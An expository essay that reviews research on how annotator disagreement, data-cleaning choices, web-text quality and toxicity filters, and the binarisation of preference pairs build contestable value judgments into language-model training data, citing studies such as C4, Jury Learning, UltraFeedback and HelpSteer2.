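|---|---|---|
| Store every label | 34% "toxic" and 66% "not toxic" | Whom to recruit, and how to train on conflicting labels |
| Predict a distribution | An estimate that 34% would call it toxic | What percentage is enough to delete it |
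| Choose a jury of twelve | 49% "toxic" with five seats for Y, 55% with six | Who picks the jury |
| Adopt a stated policy | Whatever the rule implies | Who writes the rule, and how it applies to unclear cases |

Storing every label keeps the other options open, and it may also help in training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected toxicity ratings of chatbot replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They combined the ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version:

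| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings was about 53% more effective than majority vote. Averaging did nearly as well, even though it also reduces the ratings to one number, so the benefit can't come entirely from keeping dissenting answers separate. The unanimous version probably did badly partly because it was small, since raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. The researchers measured success with a single toxicity score from another AI model, GPT-4o mini, so people who reject that model's standard need not accept the ranking of the methods.

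Researchers are also training models to predict disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with two tasks, predicting the spread of labels for an item and how a particular annotator would label it. Neither approach guarantees that a model will learn minority views. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested both on HateXplain. Training on the spread of labels was not significantly better on disputed posts than training on the majority label, and modelling each annotator separately did worse. With all three methods, roughly 70% of predictions for disputed posts matched the majority.

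Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. Their system predicts how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment, and lets a moderator choose what kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. It draws 100 juries matching that description and uses the median result. Sixteen moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord designed juries with, on average, 2.9 times as many non-white members as the pool behind an ordinary classifier. These juries changed about 14% of the decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual.

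The method shows whose judgments count, but it doesn't make that choice fair. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition. The jurors can only be people like those who labelled the original data, and the system predicts their votes. Members of the same group also disagree, so the result can depend on which of them the system draws. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a newer system that sets the weights itself, based on the annotator's group, the group a comment targets and the content. Moderators then don't have to choose a jury for every topic, but it is harder to see whose judgments count.

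A stated policy gives annotators a standard by which some answers really are mistakes. Labels based on a policy can also differ greatly from a majority vote. In DICES, the labels from Google's in-house safety experts differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened on 4%. Policy-based labels suit a company that enforces rules, but not a study of what the public considers safe.

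Ali and colleagues criticise developers who fix principles in advance, because a small group usually writes them and may leave out other people's values. Making the principles more detailed doesn't by itself prevent this. Sap and colleagues note that the bias against African American English also appears in some datasets whose annotators worked from detailed definitions.

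## What does data cleaning remove, and by whose standard?

Data cleaning can remove the people and texts that a dataset is about, whereas dropping an annotator removes an opinion. Suppose a table of survey answers has a row for a woman who left school at sixteen and earns $120,000 a year. Whoever cleans the table can keep the row, change the income or delete the row. Deleting it makes the table more accurate if the income is a typing mistake, but if she really earns that much, it makes the people surveyed look more alike than they are.

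### Odd rows, blanks and duplicates

People who work with data make such decisions constantly. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* describes an experiment in which 51 people looked for incorrect or suspicious entries in small tables based on the Canadian census. Most had technical jobs, such as data scientist or software engineer, and participants typically spent 44% of their data work on cleaning.

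In the first table, 31 people (61%) flagged at least one of two unusual but valid records: a software engineer earning $112,000 in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, and a female construction manager earning $120,000 in the Yukon. A flag does little harm if somebody then checks the record, but software that deletes every flagged record would remove valid data.

In the second table, 29 people (57%) flagged a valid entry that differed only in its formatting, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income written as "61000" with no dollar sign. The researchers count these flags as errors because the formatting doesn't change the meaning. But a program that counts qualifications would count "BACHELORS" and "Bachelor's" separately, so a person who flagged the capitals may have been doing the job well.

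The participants also had to decide whether two records, for Li Wei and Wei Li, described the same person. The researchers meant them to be different people, but 24 participants (47%) merged them. One record was for an HR manager earning $72,000 and the other for a "People Operations Lead" earning $71,000. Those could be two titles for the same job, and Chinese names put the family name first while English versions often reverse the order, so the case seems less clear than the researchers intended. More worryingly, the people who merged the records were just as confident as those who didn't. A charity that wrongly merges two donors may fail to send one of them a letter, but a benefits office that wrongly merges two claimants may stop somebody's payments. How sure to be before merging therefore depends on how harmful a wrong merge would be compared with a missed one, and the same is true when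 setting a filter's threshold.

In a fourth task, a volunteer's income was missing, and 34 people (67%) preferred to leave it blank. The researchers thought zero was a reasonable value, since volunteering is unpaid, and they count the preference for a blank as "omission bias", a tendency to avoid acting even when acting would be better. That judgment is contestable, because a volunteer may also have a pension or a paid job. If the other four people in the table earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, the average is $35,000 with the blank and $28,000 with a zero. Leaving the blank excludes the volunteer from the average, but entering zero may wrongly record that they have no income, and which error is worse depends on what the average is for.

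Only 5 of the 51 participants changed their answer to match a model's suggestion that a 35-year-old teacher had probably only finished high school. A human expert seemed to have more influence. After seeing which records an expert had flagged in the first table, 46 participants changed at least one answer, and 31 of them moved towards the expert's judgments. The comparison doesn't show that people trust experts more than software, because the tasks differed and the software's suggestion was implausible.

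The sample is small, so the true share of people who would merge the two records could easily be anywhere from 34% to 61%. The researchers also decided which answers were right and what share of wrong ones to tolerate (10% for most tasks, 50% for leaving the income blank). The experiment gives good evidence that people who clean data often flag valid records, but it did not measure how this affects a model trained on the cleaned data.

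In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023), Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues studied whether data problems are linked to people's sex, race and age, and whether automated cleaning affects the fairness of a model's predictions. They knew of no earlier research on the second question, and concluded that cleaning can make predictions less fair. This could happen when a program deletes records with missing values. Suppose 800 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to group X and 200 to group Y. If 5% of X's records and 20% of Y's have a blank, deleting the incomplete records leaves 760 from X and 160 from Y. Y's share falls from 20% to about 17%, even though the program had no information about anyone's group.

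### The first filters for web text

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers clean them with rules and classifiers. A typical process checks each page's language, looks for banned words, applies simple rules about length and layout, scores the page for quality and removes what seems toxic. Developers use different combinations of these steps, in different orders. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, an early and influential cleaned dataset built from a single month of Common Crawl.

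The first step is language identification, in which software estimates the probability that a page is in English. C4 kept only pages that scored at least 99%. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined whose pages such filters affect, using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and what their creators wrote there about their work and location. When the lowest-scoring pages were removed, one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but full of names that confused the software, which is plainly an error. Others were in two languages. Whether a Taipei restaurant's page with a menu in Chinese and English counts as English is a matter of definition, and a developer who wants a model to understand how people mix languages would keep it.

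The C4 developers then removed every page that contained any word on a list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". Somebody had originally compiled the list to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. A search engine loses little by failing to suggest "sex", but a dataset that excludes every page containing the word loses pages about sex education. The filter cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but it removed 21% of the words. Removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 words, and remaining pages about 430. One match is enough to remove a page, and a long medical article has more chances of a match than a short advertisement.

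Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of these that the researchers read, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

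The list affected dialects unevenly. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each page's most likely dialect, and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. One reason may be that some words are slurs from one speaker and friendly from another, and filtering by a word list ignores that difference.

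The 42% figure is less certain than it looks. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of the dialect with training in linguistics read pages that the same model had classified as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages classified with the lowest confidence and in only 23% of those classified with the highest. Many of the pages without them were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of what the word list removed was probably not in the dialect. But a separate program that detected grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", found that the word list had made every feature it measured rarer, so the direction of the effect seems right.

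C4 used simple rules to drop lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove buttons and navigation menus, but also a good deal of poetry. Lucy and colleagues tested 19 rules that DeepMind developed for its Gopher model. These limit symbols and repetition, for example, and require common words such as "the" and "with". The rules removed 47% of pages from websites about women's fashion, but only 19% from websites about law. By occupation, they removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors' pages. Many of the fashion pages listed products or probably relied on pictures, so a model that learns only from text may have had little to gain from them.

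Legal writing also passes C4's rules easily. The website that supplied the most text was Google's patent search, and up to about a tenth of its patents were machine translations from other languages. A clumsily translated patent has long sentences, full stops and no rude words, so these rules would not remove it.

### How a quality classifier gets its standard

The developers' standard matters most in the quality classifier, where it is also hardest to see. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* explains how to build one by reconstructing the filter for GPT-3. The researchers took 240 million words of "good" text, in equal parts from books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit, and another 240 million from ordinary web pages, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier estimates the probability that a new page came from the good set, and developers use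 that number as the page's quality score, so nobody has to say what makes a page good.

The standard therefore comes from whoever chose the examples, and from people who didn't know they were setting one. In this case, a web page counted as good if a Reddit post linking to it had at least three upvotes. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Their votes favoured big news outlets such as the BBC and *The Guardian*, and 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the pages.

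To see whose writing this standard favours, the researchers scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, with a doubling of local house prices or a quadrupling of school size going with a rise of 1 percentage point in the average score. But the effects add up, and by the researchers' estimates, a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20% do and houses cost a quarter as much. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so plenty of rural schools did well.

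The students' choice of topic mattered more. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that didn't. A student who reviews her grandmother's restaurant will usually score lower than one who comments on an election, however well each writes.

The scores also didn't match other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Pulitzer-winning poems and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction. For essays from an English exam, the question answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. These comparisons show that "quality" was a misleading name for what the filter measured. They don't prove that it was bad at its job, which was to find text that resembled the good set.

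The choice of good examples affects who benefits. Lucy and colleagues built several classifiers in the same way but with different examples. In one test they kept only the 10% of pages with the highest scores, and in another removed only the 10% with the lowest. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to anything connected with people's jobs, it would keep 10% of each occupation's pages in the first test and remove 10% in the second.

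| Examples of good text | Kept most often | Removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential specialists (27%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |

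A developer building a model to help people buy a house would have good reason to keep home inspectors' pages, which do badly under all three. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, although the relationship was weak. Some results don't fit the suspicion that these filters favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations' pages to do better than individuals' because organisations can afford editors, but nearly all the filters gave higher scores to individuals' pages. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its websites' scores.

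The newer filters have not solved the problem with dialect. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web texts that the dialect model had classified as African American and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American texts. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia for their examples of good text, so a formal reference set does not always produce the expected bias. The test used texts that the dialect model had classified with at least 80% confidence. If many of those classified as African American were lists of rappers' names, the filters may have been reacting partly to lists rather than to dialect.

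### Toxicity filters

A toxicity classifier learns from labels that depend on which categories were chosen, what annotators were asked, and who the annotators were. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compares three such classifiers, two word lists and two quality classifiers on web pages from August 2024. The researchers searched the pages for the names of people listed in a large database and measured what share of these mentions each filter would remove.

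The filters meant to reduce harm generally removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The toxicity classifier behind the Dolma dataset removed 0.9% for women and 0.3% for men. This is partly because pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. A team that wants to keep pornography out of its data will lose many of these mentions even if its filter works perfectly. Whether to then add other text about women is a value judgment, which the team can't make unless it knows about the imbalance.

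The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check, a popular classifier, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. C4's list most often matched a crude word for a penis, followed by "sex", while a list compiled from hate speech most often matched "slave". The hate speech list's five most frequent matches also included "married to", which would remove many harmless biographies. Two companies could both truthfully report that they had removed toxic text, even if they had removed mostly different sentences.

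Stranisci and Hardmeier's results suggest that developers can't rely on a quality classifier to remove toxic text. A classifier that used Wikipedia for its good examples kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. One that used pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. In both cases, flagged sentences were more likely to be kept than the average sentence. A quality classifier can keep a hateful article because it is well edited and remove a harmless recipe because it is badly formatted.

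### What a better test score justifies

Developers keep using quality classifiers because models trained on the filtered text do better on standard tests. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained small models on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering raised average accuracy from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish and from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese. Their examples of good text included material from two of the tests, which might have raised the scores, but the models also improved on tests that were not among the examples.

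Turki and colleagues suggest that quality depends on how much information a text contains and how logically it fits together, "rather than subjective preference". They have some evidence for this. A classifier that had seen only Scandinavian languages and Icelandic could pick out French text, and a model trained on its choices did slightly better on average than one trained on a French classifier's choices. This would be hard to explain if the classifiers had learned only local tastes. But Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have recognised formatting that the good examples shared in every language. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, take the opposite view and use quality filters as an example of how developers' values get into a model, although they rely on the study of school newspapers.

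To see why the scores improve, it helps to look at what the classifier calculates. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier gives a page the score

score = p_good / (p_good + p_web),

where p_good is how common that kind of page is in the good set and p_web is how common it is on the web. Suppose encyclopaedia-style articles make up 10% of the good set and 5% of the web, while logic puzzles make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. The articles score 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and the puzzles score 0.01/0.011, or 0.91. The classifier prefers the puzzles, although they are ten times rarer in the good set, because they are more unlike the rest of the web.

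Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Stricter filtering usually made their models better at answering school science questions. But for most of the good sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the text of the good set itself, and for two sets they became worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages, not simply by finding text that resembles the good examples.

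The classifiers can also learn irrelevant features. One good set consisted of fairly short texts, and the classifier trained on it learned to prefer short pages. Choosing longer examples for the good set didn't remove this preference until the researchers also shortened the ordinary pages in the comparison. A classifier trained on a different good set didn't have this preference, and the GPT-3 filter had the opposite one, since doubling the length of a school newspaper's opinion article raised its score by 9 points. Quality can't both rise and fall with length, yet developers have used both kinds of good set to improve test scores. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the size of the gains may not carry over to large models.

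A two-point rise in test score is a good reason to use a filter if the test measures what users need. It shows that the model learned more from the pages the filter kept than it would have from the same amount of unfiltered text, but not that each removed page was worse than the kept ones. The whole gain could come from removing spam, even if the filter also removed thousands of good pages about quilting. To find out whether removing those pages helped, a team would have to put them back and train the model again.

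The test may also fail to show what is missing. Deas and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language understanding contain little or no African American English. If so, a filter could remove every page in the dialect without lowering the score, and the developers would have no reason to look for a problem. The ranking of filters also depends on the test. Nait Saada and colleagues tried several good sets and found that none was best on every test, so a developer who chooses the best one is also deciding which test matters most.

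### Is it better not to filter?

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that an unfiltered crawl isn't neutral either. It reflects who has the time and money to publish, which websites the crawler visits, and how often spammers duplicate their pages. Developers also have a limited training budget, so they would have to leave out some pages even if they had no preference among them.

Removing the filters would do little for some of the groups that filters harm. By Deas and colleagues' count, African American English made up 0.11% of C4's pages before word-list filtering and 0.07% after. Its share fell by more than a third, but the dialect was already extremely rare. Even a dataset with relatively little filtering had only 0.18%, the highest share of any they studied. A developer who wanted a model to understand the dialect well would need to find more examples of it, and conversations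 might be a better source than the web.

More text isn't always better for the people it seems to represent. The three native speakers in the same study thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Some came from corporate accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The word list did some good by removing many texts that the speakers considered stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to produce. But the speakers hardly agreed about which texts those were, so another group might have wanted a different filter.

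Removing toxic text can also make models worse at recognising toxicity, as happened in an experiment by Longpre and colleagues that Stranisci and Hardmeier cite. Developers who want a model that never writes abuse but helps moderators find it may have to choose between those aims when they clean the data, or keep the abusive text and teach the model later how to treat it.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using lists of banned words to filter web text. Their evidence supports this for lists that delete a whole page because of a single word. It is weaker evidence against filtering in general, because a classifier that processes the whole page can in principle tell a medical article from pornography. Developers can also use different filters for different models. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* argues that no collection of text suits every purpose, and that even a widely accepted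 standard, such as a literary prize, reflects particular preferences.

Finally, Lucy and colleagues note that some website owners would prefer to be left out of the data because they never agreed to let companies train models on their work. The filters they tested don't account for owners' wishes, so they may remove the writing of a quilter who would gladly contribute and keep that of a journalist who objects, since news articles score well.

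## What is lost when human feedback is stored as preference pairs?

After a model has learned from the cleaned text, developers often use preference pairs to teach it which answers people prefer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quote a prompt from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response discusses factors such as style in 356 words, while the other replies in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. An annotator who picks the long response might love the detail, only slightly prefer it, or think both are poor. Each of these judgments is stored as the same pair, with the long response marked as chosen and the short one as rejected.

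### From the screen to the file

Someone first decides which responses the annotator will see. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 prompts and got responses to each from four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17. The annotator was GPT-4, though developers have used the dataset much like human feedback. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, took five responses to each prompt from a single model, Alpaca-7B. An annotator who wanted a definite answer, such as "silver", cannot record that preference if every response says that it depends.

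Researchers are still testing how best to choose which responses to pair. In one test in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), models trained on randomly selected pairs gained an average of 0.046 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.036 for UltraFeedback's method. This difference is too small to be strong evidence that random selection is better.

An annotator's choice also depends on how the question is worded, and the stored pair won't show which question was asked. Another MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response said that physical discipline isn't acceptable, and the other listed some methods. An annotator might call the list more helpful and the refusal less harmful. If asked only which response is better, the same annotator has to decide how much helpfulness and harmlessness each matter.

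Annotators then answer in the format the designers chose. In MultiPref, they either called a tie or picked the response they preferred and marked it as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs, annotators gave each response its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a preference, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant.

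Ties are usually dropped before a reward model is trained. Bansal and colleagues let annotators answer "equal", but discarded those answers because the usual training method needs a winner and a loser. They trained on judgments from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they showed each pair in both orders, counting a tie if its choice changed with the order. In the comparisons they analysed, 47% of its answers were "equal", as were 31% of people's. The remaining pairs contain no examples of two equally good answers for the reward model to learn from. Removing the "equal" button wouldn't solve this, since people without a preference would have to make one up.

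### How weights choose the winner

Binarisation, the conversion of ratings or graded comparisons into chosen/rejected pairs, often requires someone to combine several scores first. Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, while response B scores 3 and 5. The winner depends on the weights:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on honesty | A's total | B's total | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
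| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | A |

Response A wins whenever helpfulness gets more than 60% of the weight. A team could also refuse to choose any response that scores below 3 for honesty, and then response B would win whatever the weights. Two people could agree on all four scores and still disagree about which response should win, so choosing how to combine the scores is a value judgment by the first section's test.

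A file of preference pairs records which response won, but not the weights given to each criterion or the margin. If response A wins, a reader can't tell from the file that it scored 2 for honesty, or whether it won by 0.5 points or by 4.

A preference pair doesn't show how good either response was, so the chosen one may still be bad. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, explain that under the standard statistical model, pairs reveal only the difference between two responses' scores. If every response's score rose by two points, the pairs would stay the same. Knowing how good the chosen response was would be useful, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that its quality matters more than the rejected response's in DPO, a common method of training directly on pairs.

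### One set of ratings, several sets of pairs

Different teams have converted UltraFeedback's ratings into preference pairs in different ways. GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score. In separate requests, it critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score. Each response therefore had two measures of quality, the average of the four ratings and the overall score.

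Cui and colleagues preferred the average for their own reward model. They compared 340,025 of the 383,802 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt and used the margins in training.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) kept much less in *Zephyr*. To train a small chatbot, they stored the best of the four responses as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. They picked at random instead of always using the worst response because they wanted more variety and a harder training task. Suppose the four responses have average scores of 4.75, 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The 4.5 response is as likely as the 1.5 response to be stored as rejected, and the file doesn't show whether the rejected response was excellent or terrible. It keeps only one of the six possible comparisons and doesn't record the difference in scores.

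Argilla, a data annotation company, later sorted the chosen responses by score and found that some with the maximum overall score of 10 were bad. GPT-4's critiques of them were very negative. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 suspect examples and reported it. It also made a new set of pairs using the average of the four ratings, which changed the chosen response in about half of the cases.

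The fault explains only a small part of that change. Even if each of the 2,000 suspect examples belonged to a different prompt, they would affect only about 3% of the prompts. Most of the other changes must have come from using a different measure of quality, or perhaps from the method of breaking ties for first place. The score of 10 for a response that GPT-4 had just criticised was a mistake anyone would want to correct. Choosing between an overall impression and an average of four ratings is at least partly a value judgment, and it affected far more pairs.

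The preference pairs don't show which measure Tunstall and colleagues used to choose the preferred response. They write that they chose the response with the highest mean score, while Argilla says they used the overall score from the critiques. Argilla's account seems more likely, because Argilla also found the suspect scores of 10 in the Zephyr data, and an average of ratings from 1 to 5 can't reach 10.

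Argilla continued to revise its version. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, a list on the site where many developers share data, has short notes on three releases:

| Version | Score used | Stored as rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues' reward model | Average of four ratings, with margins | Lower-scoring response in nearly every pair |
| Tunstall and colleagues | Mean score (their paper) or overall score (Argilla) | One of the other three, at random |
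| Argilla's first release | Average of four ratings | One response, at random |
| Argilla's second release | The same, without prompts from a truthfulness test | One response, at random |
| Argilla's third release | The same as the second | Every rejected response |

Taking an average involves a value judgment, even though it looks neutral, because truthfulness and honesty together get half of the weight and safety isn't counted separately. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes a check of 500 pairs from a widely used binarised version. Two general-purpose reward models matched the stored choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained to judge safety matched it only 45.2% of the time. Guessing would match it 50% of the time, so the safety result is weak evidence that the pairs favour unsafe answers, and stronger evidence that a developer can't rely on them to teach safety.

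Teams can also lose the separate scores before binarisation. The documentation for Argilla's labelling tool describes an option to collect a single overall rating instead of the four separate scores, which reduces the number of requests to OpenAI. That saves money, but nobody can later try weighting the four scores differently.

Changing half of the chosen responses had little effect on scores in the usual chatbot tests. Argilla trained a model, Notus, that differed from Zephyr only in its preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on one test, compared with Zephyr's 7.34, and won 91.4% of comparisons on another, compared with Zephyr's 90.6%. As with the five screen layouts for hate speech, similar overall scores don't show that two models give the same answers. GPT-4 also scored the first test, so the results are weak evidence of whether people with other priorities would notice a difference.

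These models are old, but the conversion is still used. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training on a version with one randomly rejected response per prompt, after removing samples longer than 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

A developer can get a preference by asking an annotator to compare two responses, or by asking for a separate rating of each and seeing which is higher. Bansal and colleagues tried both methods on the same 500 pairs of responses, with ratings on a seven-point scale. For both, they told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment.

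| Ratings and direct comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Gave the same result | 40.6% |
| Gave a tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs. In most of those cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which is a milder conflict than choosing opposite responses. But when both formats gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, which is not much better than the 33% or so expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

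The format may not be responsible for all of this, because people also disagree when they answer in the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's comparisons with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. These figures are not strictly comparable, since one involves a majority vote, but changing the format seems to have altered the answers about as much as changing the person did. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how often people give the same answer when they repeat the task in the same format.

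Some evidence suggests that which response people prefer depends on whether they compare the responses or rate them separately. For one pair, the people comparing the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instruction. Responses also tended to be closer in perceived quality when comparisons and ratings disagreed. The stored winner is therefore least reliable when the margin is small, and a pair doesn't record the margin.

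The format people use to judge a model's responses can also affect which training data seem better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate against an older OpenAI model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. A team that collects comparisons and then tests its model with comparisons could easily overestimate the advantage of collecting them. These models are now several generations old, but the same risk applies to any test that uses the same format as the training data.

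### Why annotators prefer different responses

When several people judge each pair, binarisation also removes their disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even after excluding cases where nobody felt strongly. They examined samples of these disagreements by hand and identified ten causes, five of which are listed here. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

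| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

People can reasonably disagree about how long the answer to the necklace question should be. Someone choosing a first gift for a partner might want the 356-word answer, while someone standing in a shop might want the 53-word one. Style preferences are so common in this kind of data that Lambert describes this stage of training as largely about style.

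Annotators with the same priorities can still disagree because they understand a request differently. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Disagreements over responses with errors may or may not reflect values, since some annotators may miss a wrong fact while others notice it but still think the response is more useful. The samples were small, and Zhang and colleagues agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples independently, so the percentages are rough.

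Both datasets originally included only the combined judgments. The first release of HelpSteer2 also left out the examples with the most disagreement, so its users could easily have overestimated how much people agreed. Zhang and colleagues worked with the datasets' makers to publish the individual answers.

One reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which don't show when annotators disagreed, favored one response almost as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

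Even with every annotator's answer stored, ordinary reward models remained no better than chance at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. Models designed to predict a range of opinions did somewhat better. They learned from individual annotators' ratings, or from their judgments of whether two responses were tied or one was slightly or significantly better, so a developer who has only the final pairs can't train such a model.

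### What fuller records keep

Some datasets keep more of what people said. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links people's scores for responses from many models to a survey about who they are and what they want from a chatbot. Researchers can therefore check whether older and younger people prefer different answers, or change how much each group counts. HelpSteer2-Preference later added direct comparisons of responses that people had already rated in HelpSteer2, with the strength of each preference and a written reason for it.

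Liu, Shi and Sun reduce PRISM to preference pairs to explain the standard method. In one of their examples, a person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The pair doesn't show whether the person liked it because it was correct, because it was a full sentence or because it came with a warning that it might be out of date. A model that learns to favor the warning might add warnings to answers that don't need them. A written reason would help to prevent this, although people don't always know why they prefer something.

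Reasons also help catch mistakes. Argilla found the fault in UltraFeedback because Cui and colleagues had published GPT-4's critiques with its scores. If they had released only the pairs, a bad response stored as chosen would have looked like an odd preference.

Fuller records take longer to collect, since writing a reason is slower than clicking a button, and personal details can make an annotator identifiable even without a name. A team might reasonably ask every annotator how strong each preference is and why they hold it, but publish ages or nationalities only in broad groups.

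### Why developers still use pairs

One advantage of pairs is that comparing answers is often easier than writing or rating them. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that many people who couldn't write an ideal answer can say which of two answers is better. Bansal and colleagues note that it is hard to rate a response to a complex request, such as a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. Most people don't have a clear idea of what makes such a poem a 5 instead of a 6, but they may still know which of two poems they like more.

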